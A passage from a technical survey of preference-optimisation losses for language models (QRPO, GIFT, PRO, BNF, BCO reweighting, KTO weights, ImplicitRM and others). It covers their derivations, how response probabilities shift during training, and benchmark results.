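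where $\alpha$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the reference model's responses. The model predicts $\sigma(s)$, and cross-entropy is lowest when the two match, so the optimal score is $r/\alpha - \log Z(x)$. Apart from the units, this is the same optimum as in regression. Explicit rewards therefore don't require squared error.

NCA estimates $Z(x)$ by averaging $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the group with equal weights, which avoids RPO's problem. This average is correct only if the responses come from the reference model, but other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback. The theory also requires $\beta = 1$ in the score. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal changes in log-probability are ten times as large as in the theory.

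Chen and colleagues also tested InfoNCA, which compares all the responses in a group at once. It converts their rewards into shares that sum to one and trains the model so that its scores give the same shares. The partition term cancels, as it does in DPO. DPO is the special case of InfoNCA with two responses and a very small $\alpha$. A single response always has a share of 1, so training on it with InfoNCA has no effect.

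On MT-Bench, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.63 with InfoNCA, 7.52 with NCA, 7.34 with DPO and 7.12 with KTO. When DPO also used all four responses, it scored 7.22 with the best response paired with each of the others and 7.38 with every possible pair, so the extra responses alone don't explain the lead of InfoNCA and NCA on this benchmark. The gaps are small and date from early 2024, and methods that looked better than DPO then have often lost their lead after tuning.

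### QRPO

QRPO (Quantile Reward Policy Optimization) changes the reward so that its partition term has a known value. Estimating this term from samples is infeasible when $\beta$ is small, because rare, high-reward responses dominate the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1, a usable estimate needs around $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, or more than $10^{43}$.

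The partition function depends only on how rewards are distributed among the reference model's responses. QRPO therefore replaces each reward with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If the rewards are continuous, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, and the partition function is a simple integral:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

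At $\beta = 0.1$, the partition term is 0.77, so the loss is $(q - 0.77 - s)^2$. A response at the 90th percentile has an optimal score of 0.13, a gain of 1.3 nats. The best response gains 2.3 nats, which makes it about ten times as probable, while a median response loses 2.7 nats. At the optimum, only the top 23% of responses gain probability, and only the top 5% do at $\beta = 0.01$.

The method needs a scorer that can rate new text. Before training, the reference model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model or a set of tests scores them. A log of users' thumbs-up labels can't be used to score new responses directly, so a developer with only a log would first have to train a scorer.

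Sampling also makes the quantiles coarse. With ten reference responses, the estimate for a median response has a standard error of 0.16. With one, the estimate is 1 if the labelled response scores at least as high as the reference response and 0 otherwise. The best models used one reference response per prompt on one dataset and three on the other. With one reference response, QRPO is close to comparing two responses, although it updates the model on only one of them.

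The formula fails for five-point ratings because many responses tie. Matrenok and colleagues derive, but do not test, a version for this case, in which the developer counts how often each rating occurs among the reference responses. Suppose that 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of them have ratings of 1 to 5. The quantile of a 4 is then 0.75 and that of a 5 is 1. At $\beta = 0.1$ the partition term is 0.87, so training aims to raise the log-probability of a response rated 5 by 1.3 nats and lower that of a 4 by 1.2. A 4 therefore counts as a bad response on a prompt where the reference model usually does well.

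The main experiments trained 225 models per method on the same rewards from ArmoRM, a reward model. One baseline, REBEL, also uses squared error, but it takes two responses to the same prompt and fits the difference between the model's scores to the difference between the rewards, so the partition term cancels. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the best model from each method.

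| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO came first or tied for first every time, but it led SimPO by at most 2.8 points. Its lead over REBEL was larger, which suggests that regression can work well without pairs, though REBEL used the original rewards rather than quantiles. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 20.9% for the model before training.

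The scores also seem to carry useful information that preference pairs leave out. ArmoRM's training was designed to counter the usual bias towards long answers. Longer answers still tended to have higher log-ratio scores in models trained with DPO and SimPO, which used only ArmoRM's preference between two responses. This tendency was much weaker with QRPO and REBEL, which used ArmoRM's scores.

Matrenok and colleagues did not run KTO or DRO, so the study doesn't show whether QRPO beats other methods for single labels.

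### GIFT

GIFT (Group-relative Implicit Fine-Tuning) removes the partition term by standardising scores within a group. In *GIFT* (Wang, 2025), the model being trained writes 16 new responses to each prompt, and a reward model or an answer checker scores them. GIFT subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It does the same with the log-ratios, then minimises the squared difference between each response's two standardised values.

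Subtracting the average removes the partition term, which is the same for every response to a prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation removes $\beta$. If four responses have rewards of 5, 4, 4 and 3, their standardised rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Log-ratios of 1, 0, 0 and −1 nats standardise to the same values, but so do log-ratios of 10, 0, 0 and −10. The loss therefore fixes the relative spacing of the responses but not how far the model should move from the reference.

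Wang proves that the loss reaches zero exactly when the model is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for some $\beta$, which can differ between prompts, and calls this an adaptive $\beta$. But every positive $\beta$ gives zero loss, so the $\beta$ the model ends up with depends on the course of training. Training has to skip groups whose rewards are all equal, because they have no spread to divide by.

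On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GIFT had a length-controlled win rate of 48.8%, compared with 35.3% with GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the rates were 61.4% and 53.1%. The smaller model's answers were nearly twice as long with GIFT as with GRPO. Dubois and colleagues' test with concise and detailed prompts showed that the length correction is imperfect, so length could explain part of the smaller model's 13-point gap. On Arena-Hard, with a correction for style, the smaller model did no better with GIFT than with GRPO (3.0 against 3.2), while the larger one scored 15.3 with GIFT and 7.7 with GRPO.

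The mathematics results are less open to this objection because the checker grades only the final answer. GIFT learned faster than GRPO on mathematics and usually had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. But like GRPO, it needs a scorer to grade every new response, so it can't train directly on a fixed log of human ratings.

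## How response probabilities move during training

Cross-entropy with a soft target, like squared error, specifies how far a labelled response's probability should move. DPO's loss specifies only how far apart the probabilities of the two responses in a pair should move, and in practice training with it often makes the chosen response less likely.

### Why both responses can lose probability

If the chosen response scores 1 and the rejected one scores −1, the DPO loss is 0.127. The loss stays the same if both scores fall by 4, to −3 and −5. But at $\beta = 0.1$, this drop moves the chosen response's log-probability from 10 nats above its value under the reference model to 30 nats below it.

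DPO can lower the probability of both responses, even though each update pushes the chosen one up and the rejected one down. This happens because the two responses share most of the model's internal computation, so pushing one down can also lower a similar one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall of the chosen response "likelihood displacement" and show that it can happen even with short responses and little data. They trained Llama 3 8B on a single prompt to prefer "Yes" to "No". Averaged over ten such runs, the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point.

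The lost probability can go to unwanted responses. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to unsafe prompts and marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO reduced the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the most distinct responses prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding a fine-tuning term did.

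Later studies found the same fall in other settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on held-out test data as well as training data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes.

### What a per-example loss fixes

When the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, cross-entropy with a fixed offset raises the chosen response more strongly than DPO does. At scores of −3 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one, DPO gives them weights of $0.12\beta$ and $-0.12\beta$. Cross-entropy with hard labels and an offset of zero gives them $0.95\beta$ and $-0.007\beta$, so nearly all of the update goes into restoring the chosen response. BCO's moving offset loses much of this protection because it falls with the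 scores.

A per-example loss controls the labelled response's own score, but not which other responses gain the probability taken from a bad one. A language model computes a raw score for every token and converts these scores into probabilities. Gradient descent on a bad token lowers its raw score and raises every other token's in proportion to that token's current probability. The table shows one large step (a step size of 1 on the raw scores) with four possible tokens:

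| Token | Label | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B | none | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| C | none | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| D | bad | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A gains more probability than D loses, and B and C become less likely although nobody rated them. If B was the best answer, the thumbs-down on D made the model worse. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with demonstrating this in language models, under the name "squeezing effect". *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small model trained with DPO, where probability shifted to outputs that were already likely and both labelled responses became less likely. A soft target limits how much probability leaves the bad response, but the loss doesn't control where that probability goes.

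### PRO splits the DPO loss in two

Guo and colleagues trace the falling probabilities to one part of DPO's loss. With $h = s_w - s_l$, the identity $\log\sigma(h) - \log\sigma(-h) = h$ splits the loss on a pair exactly:

$$-\log\sigma(h) = \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}(s_w - s_l)}_{\text{optimiser}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(h) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-h)\right]}_{\text{regulariser}}$$

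The optimiser part of the loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with constant strength. It has a separate term for each response, so it also works without pairs. The regulariser part doesn't depend on which response won. It equals the soft pairwise loss for a tie, which is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Guo and colleagues prove the same split for an ideal version of DPO that averages over every possible pair of responses. In that version, the regulariser also compares each labelled response with all the unlabelled ones, so it grows if the probabilities of the labelled responses fall together. Ordinary DPO compares only the two labelled responses, so its regulariser does not penalise a shared fall.

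Comparing all possible responses is infeasible. PRO (Proximalized Preference Optimization) therefore treats every unlabelled response as part of one "hyper response" $\mathcal{H}$, whose probability is 1 minus that of the labelled ones. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l) + \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(s_y - s_{\mathcal{H}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(s_{\mathcal{H}} - s_y)\right]$$

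Since $\mathcal{H}$ has nearly all the probability before and after training, its log-ratio score is almost zero, and Guo and colleagues set it to exactly zero in their experiments. Each added term is then soft binary cross-entropy with a target of 0.5 and an offset of 0, so PRO for pairs is DPO plus a pull on each response towards the reference model. If the scores could take any value, the loss would be lowest at 0.76 for the preferred response and −0.76 for the other, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means their log-probabilities change by 7.6 nats in opposite directions. PRO doesn't distinguish between the responses inside $\mathcal{H}$, so squeezing can still occur among them.

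For single labels, let $g$ be ½ for a good response and −½ for a bad one, and let $\alpha$ be the strength of the regulariser. The loss is

$$-g\,s + \alpha\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-s)\right]$$

Its derivative is $\alpha\,\big(\sigma(s) - \tfrac{1}{2} - g/\alpha\big)$, which is $\alpha$ times the derivative of soft binary cross-entropy with the target

$$t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{\alpha}$$

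At the default $\alpha$ of 2.5, good responses have a target of 0.7 and bad ones 0.3. The paper doesn't describe its method in terms of targets, but the equivalence follows from the loss in its main text. (An appendix has an extra $\beta$ before the regulariser, which conflicts with that definition and is probably a misprint.) PRO's experiments on binary labels are therefore a closer test of the soft loss than NCA's, though all good responses share one target and no target comes from a rating.

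### PRO's results

Guo and colleagues first trained Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with $\beta = 0.1$. With DPO, the model's answers grew much longer during training and its win rate fell. With KTO, answers grew from 114 to 236 tokens, and Guo and colleagues suggest that KTO's vanishing gradients may be the cause. With PRO, the model's answer length and win rate stayed stable whether it was trained on pairs or binary labels.

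They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. The table gives each method's best results over a range of $\beta$. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.4% | 5.52 | 19.2% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 5.98 | 25.7% |
| NCA | 17.2% | 6.03 | 26.4% |
| PRO, pairs | 20.2% | 6.06 | 29.0% |
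| PRO, binary labels | 20.5% | 6.06 | 30.1% |

Binary labels did as well as pairs here, but they came from splitting those pairs. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

With ratings, PRO uses several responses to each prompt. With four responses, it averaged 39.1% over six benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for NCA. With two, PRO averaged 38.2% and NCA 37.8%. The experiments did not include ratings with one response per prompt.

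The most informative experiment for soft targets used very unbalanced data. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of either the good or the bad responses, reweighted the rest so that both kinds counted equally, and varied $\alpha$. This parameter changes only how far the scores should move, since the weights at the start of training are always $0.5\beta$ in size. The table converts each $\alpha$ into targets and optimal changes, assuming $\beta$ stayed at 0.003, the best value on the full data.

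| $\alpha$ | Targets (good, bad) | Optimal change (nats) | Win rate, 1% of good kept | Win rate, 1% of bad kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.70, 0.30 | ±282 | 5.6% | 48.9% |
| 10 | 0.55, 0.45 | ±67 | 35.2% | 50.6% |
| 17.5 | 0.53, 0.47 | ±38 | 57.2% | 47.8% |
| 25 | 0.52, 0.48 | ±27 | 52.0% | 47.9% |

With few good responses, the model repeated meaningless tokens. Moving the targets closer to 0.5 fixed this, and the model then beat the 53.4% that PRO reached on the full data. PRO's result used an $\alpha$ of 2.5, so softer targets might have improved it too. With few bad responses, the targets hardly mattered. A finite optimum can therefore make a large difference, at least when $\beta$ is very small and the model trains on the same few good examples at a hundred times the usual weight.

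### The Bidirectional Negative Feedback loss

*As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different cause of collapse. When fine-tuning raises a token's probability $p$, the gradient on its raw score has size $1-p$, so it shrinks as the token becomes more likely. If training reverses the sign to lower a bad token's probability, the same factor grows from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.95 at $p = 0.05$, so the score falls faster as the token becomes less likely.

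DPO counteracts this by reducing its weight as the scores separate. But in mathematics, a correct solution and a wrong one may differ in a single token. In Mao and colleagues' example, the correct token has a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, a difference of 2.8 nats. If the reference model gave both the same probability, DPO's weight at $\beta = 0.1$ has dropped only from $0.5\beta$ to $0.43\beta$. The probability of the rejected solution therefore keeps falling, as does that of the correct steps it contains.

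The Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss works token by token. For each token in a response, it builds a target distribution over the vocabulary. The token itself gets $\min(p/p_{\text{ref}},\,1)$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model, and the other tokens share the remainder in proportion to their current probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy against this distribution, averaged over the response, with the sign reversed for bad responses. Before dividing by length, the gradient on the token's raw score has size

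$$\begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } p \ge p_{\text{ref}}\\[2pt] p\,\dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}} & \text{if } p < p_{\text{ref}} \end{cases}$$

BNF's push on a token is strongest when the token's probability $p$ equals its reference probability, and it weakens as $p moves away from that value in either direction. For a bad token with $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.5$, the push shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 as $p$ falls to 0.05. The same formula applies to good tokens, so BNF, like KTO, does little to raise the probability of a good response that other updates have made unlikely. The loss needs the reference model, but no paired response, $\beta$ or offset.

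Mao and colleagues compared BNF with models that Meng and colleagues had tuned and released. The Arena-Hard figures are length-controlled win rates, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Method | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 8B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9% | 78.5% | 19.2% | 42.7% |
| DPO | 60.4% | 70.5% | 29.8% | 42.2% |
| SimPO | 52.2% | 56.6% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
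| KTO | 45.4% | 78.8% | 27.8% | 42.6% |
| BNF | 54.8% | 77.0% | 35.2% | 39.7% |

BNF came second on Arena-Hard with both models and lost much less mathematical ability than SimPO. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it performed about the same as DPO.

One experiment simulated unpaired data by randomly removing one response from every pair. The Llama model trained on this data had an Arena-Hard win rate of 49.3%, compared with 54.8% on full pairs, while its GSM8K accuracy rose to 80.1%. Removing the responses also halved their number, so the lower win rate may not be due to the lack of pairing. In a separate test on mathematical preference data, DPO's accuracy rose slightly and then fell sharply, while BNF's accuracy did not collapse.

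### Response length

BNF and SimPO average over tokens, whereas DPO, KTO and BCO sum over them. With single labels, this choice determines what a target means for responses of different lengths. The table uses a target of 0.75 and starts both kinds of score at a predicted approval of 0.5. The length-normalised score needs a separate offset for each response to start there.

| Score | Length in tokens | Optimal gain (nats) | Gain per token (nats) | Weight per token at the start |
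|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, $\beta = 0.1$ | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Log-ratio, $\beta = 0.1$ | 200 | 11 | 0.055 | 0.025 |
| Length-normalised, $\beta = 2$ | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Length-normalised, $\beta = 2$ | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |

A log-ratio score sums over tokens, so drift affects it more in long responses. If training on other examples lowers every token's log-probability by 0.02 nats, a 500-token response loses 10 nats and its score falls by 1, while a 20-token response's score falls by only 0.04. The loss then pushes long good responses back up strongly and barely pushes long bad ones down.

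A length-normalised score avoids this, but it gives each token of a 20-token response ten times the weight of a token in a 200-token response. If users mostly give a thumbs-up to short answers, each token in those answers will have a large influence.

Neither using length normalisation nor omitting it reliably controls how long the trained model's answers are. Mao and colleagues found that DPO shortened the Llama model's answers on Wild-Bench, a set of difficult user questions, from 2,975 to 2,665 on average. SimPO, despite its length normalisation, lengthened the Mistral model's answers from 2,832 to 3,214. The starting model seems to affect length as much as the loss does.

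### Drift without a reference model

A length-normalised score computed from the trained model alone doesn't include the response's probability before training. If no other term in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point, only a finite target, a small learning rate and early stopping limit how far it drifts.

With a target of 0, the downward push on a bad response weakens only slowly as its score falls. For a 200-token response to go from a predicted approval of 0.5 to about 0.01, its log-probability must fall by 44 nats with a log-ratio score at $\beta = 0.1$, or by 440 nats with SimPO's score at $\beta = 2$. With SimPO's score, a target of 0.25 would stop the fall at 110 nats. Hugging Face advises lowering the learning rate along with $\beta$ in KTO, which makes sense because a smaller $\beta$ permits larger changes in log-probability.

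Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, replace the missing anchor with two terms that each act on one response. One is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response, and the other penalises very low token probabilities in the rejected response. At their settings, a token's penalty is 0.01 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.1 at a probability of 0.01. They report that SLIME beat DPO and SimPO on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, but they used one fixed setting for each method. Both terms could work with single labels, although Afanasyev and Iov tested them only on pairs.

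Even with a reference model, training may make rejected responses much less probable while the chosen ones hold steady. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times with a length-normalised form of DPO, a reference model and a fine-tuning term. The chosen responses kept almost the same probability, and at least 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected responses came from the rejected ones becoming less probable. The log-probability of rejected tokens fell by about 14 nats on average, or roughly 6 when measured at higher numerical precision.

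Accuracy at extracting fields from financial filings barely changed (−0.6 points), but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points. The preference data had no examples of either task. Most of the damage occurred as the difference between the scores grew from 1 to 3. With soft targets such as 0.75 and 0.25, the difference would stop growing at 2.2, which might have prevented some of the damage. But the cause is uncertain because the pairs were synthetic and easy to tell apart, and Yuan did not run a version without the fine-tuning term.

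### Training on only good or only bad responses

If every label is good, the single-response loss with an offset of zero becomes a form of fine-tuning in which the updates for each response shrink as its score rises. If every label is bad, the loss only pushes down the probability of the labelled responses, and squeezing determines which other responses become more likely. ULMA's experiments with one kind of label showed that the logistic loss handles bad examples better than simply minimising their likelihood does.

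Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, derive what a loss on bad examples needs. Their aim is a model that writes what the reference model would write, minus the bad responses. Fitting a model to that distribution means raising the probability of everything the reference model writes while lowering that of the bad responses. The resulting objective, to be maximised, is

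$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\pi_\theta\big] - (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi_\theta\big] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

where $w$ balances the two kinds of label and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the anchor. They compute the KL term over the whole vocabulary at each token. Unlike a log-ratio score, it therefore also constrains the tokens that nobody labelled, which limits squeezing.

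The experiments used simulated control tasks and Gemma 2B, a small language model. For Gemma, a reward model sorted the model's own responses into good and bad. Training on good examples alone was stable at any $\kappa$, including zero. Training on bad examples alone worked only when $\kappa$ was above about 1, and could collapse at lower values. Gemma learned fastest when trained on both kinds.

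A robot-stacking experiment had only one label for each situation. Imitating all the recorded behaviour earned a reward of 24, and imitating only the good part earned 27. Imitating everything while pushing away from the bad part earned 77, and adding the good labels raised the reward to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset to make the effect strong, so bad labels may help less on other datasets.

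According to Hugging Face, KTO should in theory have at least one good and one bad example, but some users have trained successfully on only one kind. It recommends a conservative learning rate when all the examples are bad. Its trainer offers a loss called APO-zero, which raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones without estimating KTO's reference point. Hugging Face recommends this loss when the good responses are better than the model's usual output. The same comparison is worth making before training on good labels alone, because a thumbs-up on an older model's answer may mark a response worse than the current model's usual output.

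## Learning from skewed, implicit and partly labelled feedback

An assistant that writes well and codes badly will get most of its thumbs-up on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down on coding prompts. A model trained on this feedback can lower its loss by learning which topics get approval, without learning what separates good code from bad. Most experiments so far avoided this problem because they split pairs into one good and one bad example, so every prompt had both.

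### Prompt mismatch and BCO's reweighting

Jung and colleagues use the same example to motivate a part of BCO that corrects for the mismatch. Suppose the log has 500 labels on writing and 500 on coding, and users approve of 80% of the writing answers and 20% of the coding answers. If the model can't tell answers apart within a topic, cross-entropy is lowest when writing answers score 1.39 above the offset and coding answers score 1.39 below it. At $\beta = 0.1$, a typical coding answer then becomes 14 nats less probable than if it had scored at the offset. The lost probability goes to other responses to coding prompts, such as refusals or vague advice, which may be no better.

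The 2024 version of BCO gives each thumbs-down example a weight equal to the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}$$

where $p^+(x)$ is the prompt's share of the thumbs-up data and $p^-(x)$ its share of the thumbs-down data. Thumbs-up examples keep a weight of 1.

| Topic | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Weight of each thumbs-down | Weighted thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 400 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
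| Coding | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |

Both kinds of label now have the same mix of topics, so the topic no longer predicts the label.

Most real prompts occur only once, so counting them can't show how common each one is in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Jung and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether its label was a thumbs-up. If the two labels are equally common, the classifier's predicted odds equal the density ratio. The classifier consists of a frozen text-embedding model with 137 million parameters, followed by eight logistic regressions fitted to different splits of the data. The method assumes that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data differ only in their mix of prompts, which means that for any given prompt, good and bad responses must look the same whichever half of the data the prompt came from.

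The reweighting also acts as an offset for each prompt. If raters approve of a response with probability $q$, and the classifier predicts an approval rate of $\bar q(x)$ for its prompt, the weighted cross-entropy is lowest at

$$s^* = \delta + \text{logit}(q) - \text{logit}\big(\bar q(x)\big)$$

In the earlier example, two answers to an easy prompt had approval rates of 90% and 75%, and two answers to a hard one had rates of 25% and 10%. With $\delta = 0$ and a perfect classifier, the optimal scores are 0.65 and −0.45 on the easy prompt and 0.45 and −0.65 on the hard one. The better answer to each prompt rises and the worse one falls, which no shared offset could achieve. This follows from the formula, but Jung and colleagues don't present their method this way. In practice, a small classifier will recognise broad topics more easily than the difficulty of a particular prompt. A very large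 one could memorise individual labels, which would make the weights extreme.

A drawback of the correction is that the coding examples in the table now have only a fifth of the total weight, so training concentrates on writing, where the assistant needs the least help. Jung and colleagues also tried the reverse, weighting the thumbs-up examples by the inverse ratio, which would favour coding here. In three tests that compared models with answers from different chatbots, the reversed version did best in one and worse than no reweighting in another.

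One experiment imitated a real log by using the UltraFeedback responses of a single chatbot and counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. For GPT-3.5's responses, the labels were fairly evenly mixed on conversational prompts, but few were thumbs-up on question-answering prompts. The table shows how often a 1.6-billion-parameter model then beat GPT-3.5's answers.

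| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 12.18% |
| With the moving offset | 13.75% |
| With reweighting | 14.84% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16% |

The gains are small, and Jung and colleagues don't consider either change significant on its own. With one logistic regression instead of eight, the full method scored 14.60%, less than a percentage point above the moving offset alone. More convincingly, reweighting helped with both base models they tried and with the responses of all three chatbots.

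Another experiment made the mismatch severe by taking good examples mainly from one set of prompts and bad examples mainly from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of response, KTO made the model worse on the type of prompt that supplied the bad examples, as did BCO without reweighting. Full BCO still improved the model on those prompts. A low learning rate may again have hurt KTO's results.

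The version of BCO that Jung and colleagues published in July 2025 omits the reweighting, so an implementation based on it does not correct for this kind of skew.

### Too few good examples

A log can also have far more of one label than the other, even if the topics match. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by randomly discarding good responses before training Llama-7B with KTO. When they discarded 90%, ten bad responses remained for every good one, and most bad responses no longer had a good counterpart. KTO still matched or beat DPO trained on all the pairs.

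They corrected for the imbalance with KTO's class weights, setting $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D = 13.33$. This gave the good examples 1.33 times the total weight of the bad ones, which is within the range they recommend.

These weights change which responses count as good. When raters disagree about a response, KTO raises its probability if the share $q$ who approve satisfies

$$\lambda_D\, q > \lambda_U\,(1-q)$$

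With a $\lambda_D$ of 13.33, training reinforces any response with more than 7% approval. This was reasonable in the experiment, because deleting 90% of the good labels lowers a 43% approval share to 7%. But if thumbs-up are rare because the model writes few good answers, the same weights would reinforce a response that 92% of users dislike. A developer therefore needs to know why one label is rare before choosing class weights.

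Random deletion also leaves the mix of prompts roughly unchanged. The experiment shows that KTO can cope with unequal numbers of labels, but the assistant that is good at writing and poor at coding has a different problem, which class weights don't fix.

### Silence is not disapproval

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The study recorded the mouse movements and gaze of paid workers as they questioned chatbots. Models given only the text were about 55% accurate at predicting which of two responses a worker preferred, and adding the mouse and gaze data raised the accuracy to 64%. The workers had to rate every response, though, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary users do.

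Copying, sharing or clicking on a response is a more common sign of approval. But a user who doesn't copy a response may still have liked it. People often copy useful facts into documents but rarely copy friendly conversation. If a developer treats every uncopied response as bad, training will penalise conversational responses even when users liked them.

ImplicitRM, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, trains a reward model on such data. It assumes that a user copies a response only if they like it and are also in a situation where they would act on that. Each response then falls into one of four groups:

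| | Would act | Would not act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the response | copied | not copied |
| Dislikes the response | not copied | not copied |

One network estimates the probability $a$ that the user likes the response, and another estimates the probability $c$ that they would act. A copied response gets a target of 1. By Bayes' rule, and leaving out a small constant that ImplicitRM adds for stability, an uncopied response gets

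$$t = \frac{a\,(1-c)}{1-ac}$$

The reward model then trains with cross-entropy on these soft targets, which come from the model's own estimates rather than from ratings. Suppose $a$ is 0.7. If users rarely copy this type of response even when they like it ($c = 0.2$), the lack of a copy is weak evidence of dislike, and the target is 0.65. If they nearly always copy what they like ($c = 0.9$), the target drops to 0.19. Training recomputes the targets at each step as the two estimates change.

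Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities of the four groups are correct. This condition is hard to meet because we can estimate only the product $ac$ from the log. For example, a copy rate of 14% fits $a = 0.7$ and $c = 0.2$ just as well as $a = 0.2$ and $c = 0.7$. The loss is also symmetric between the two networks, so something else has to determine which one represents approval, such as how the networks are initialized or a separate set of explicit ratings.

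The method worked well in their experiments. They took three datasets with known labels, converted each label to good or bad, and hid many of the good ones to simulate users who don't act. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains.

| Dataset | Silence treated as bad | Best alternative method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
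| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of ImplicitRM's gain comes from no longer treating a missing reaction as disapproval, and several older methods achieve much of the same gain. The gain is smaller when satisfied users react more often. On UltraFeedback, when 10% of liked responses got a reaction, ImplicitRM's $R^2$ was about 0.65 higher than that of a model that treated missing reactions as disapproval, compared with about 0.10 higher when 90% did.

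Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models with reinforcement learning. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM and 0.84 when trained with the reward model fitted by counting silence as bad.

The experiments simulated all the implicit feedback, and the chance that a user acted on a response depended on its true label. In a real log, that chance would also depend on the topic, as the contrast between facts and conversation suggests, which is a harder case. The method also assumes that copying a response always signals approval, but people also copy faulty code to ask what is wrong with it. A developer could use the same targets to train a language model directly with the single-response loss, but the experiments did not test this.

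### Other users' texts as bad examples

Personalisation has a similar shortage of examples labelled bad. A user's past headlines or reviews show how that person writes, but none of them are marked as bad. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-BPO, a method built on BCO that treats the user's own texts as good examples and other people's texts as bad ones. But other people's headlines are mostly competent, so training against them also penalises the qualities they share with the user's own.

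The correction treats other people's texts as a mixture. A share $\alpha$ resembles what the user would write, and the rest is truly different. Let $\mathcal{L}^+$ be the average cross-entropy with a target of 1 and $\mathcal{L}^-$ the average with a target of 0. Then

$$\mathcal{L}^-_{\text{others}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}^-_{\text{own}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}^-_{\text{different}}$$

Solving for the last term gives the loss on the truly different texts without anyone having to identify them. C-BPO minimises

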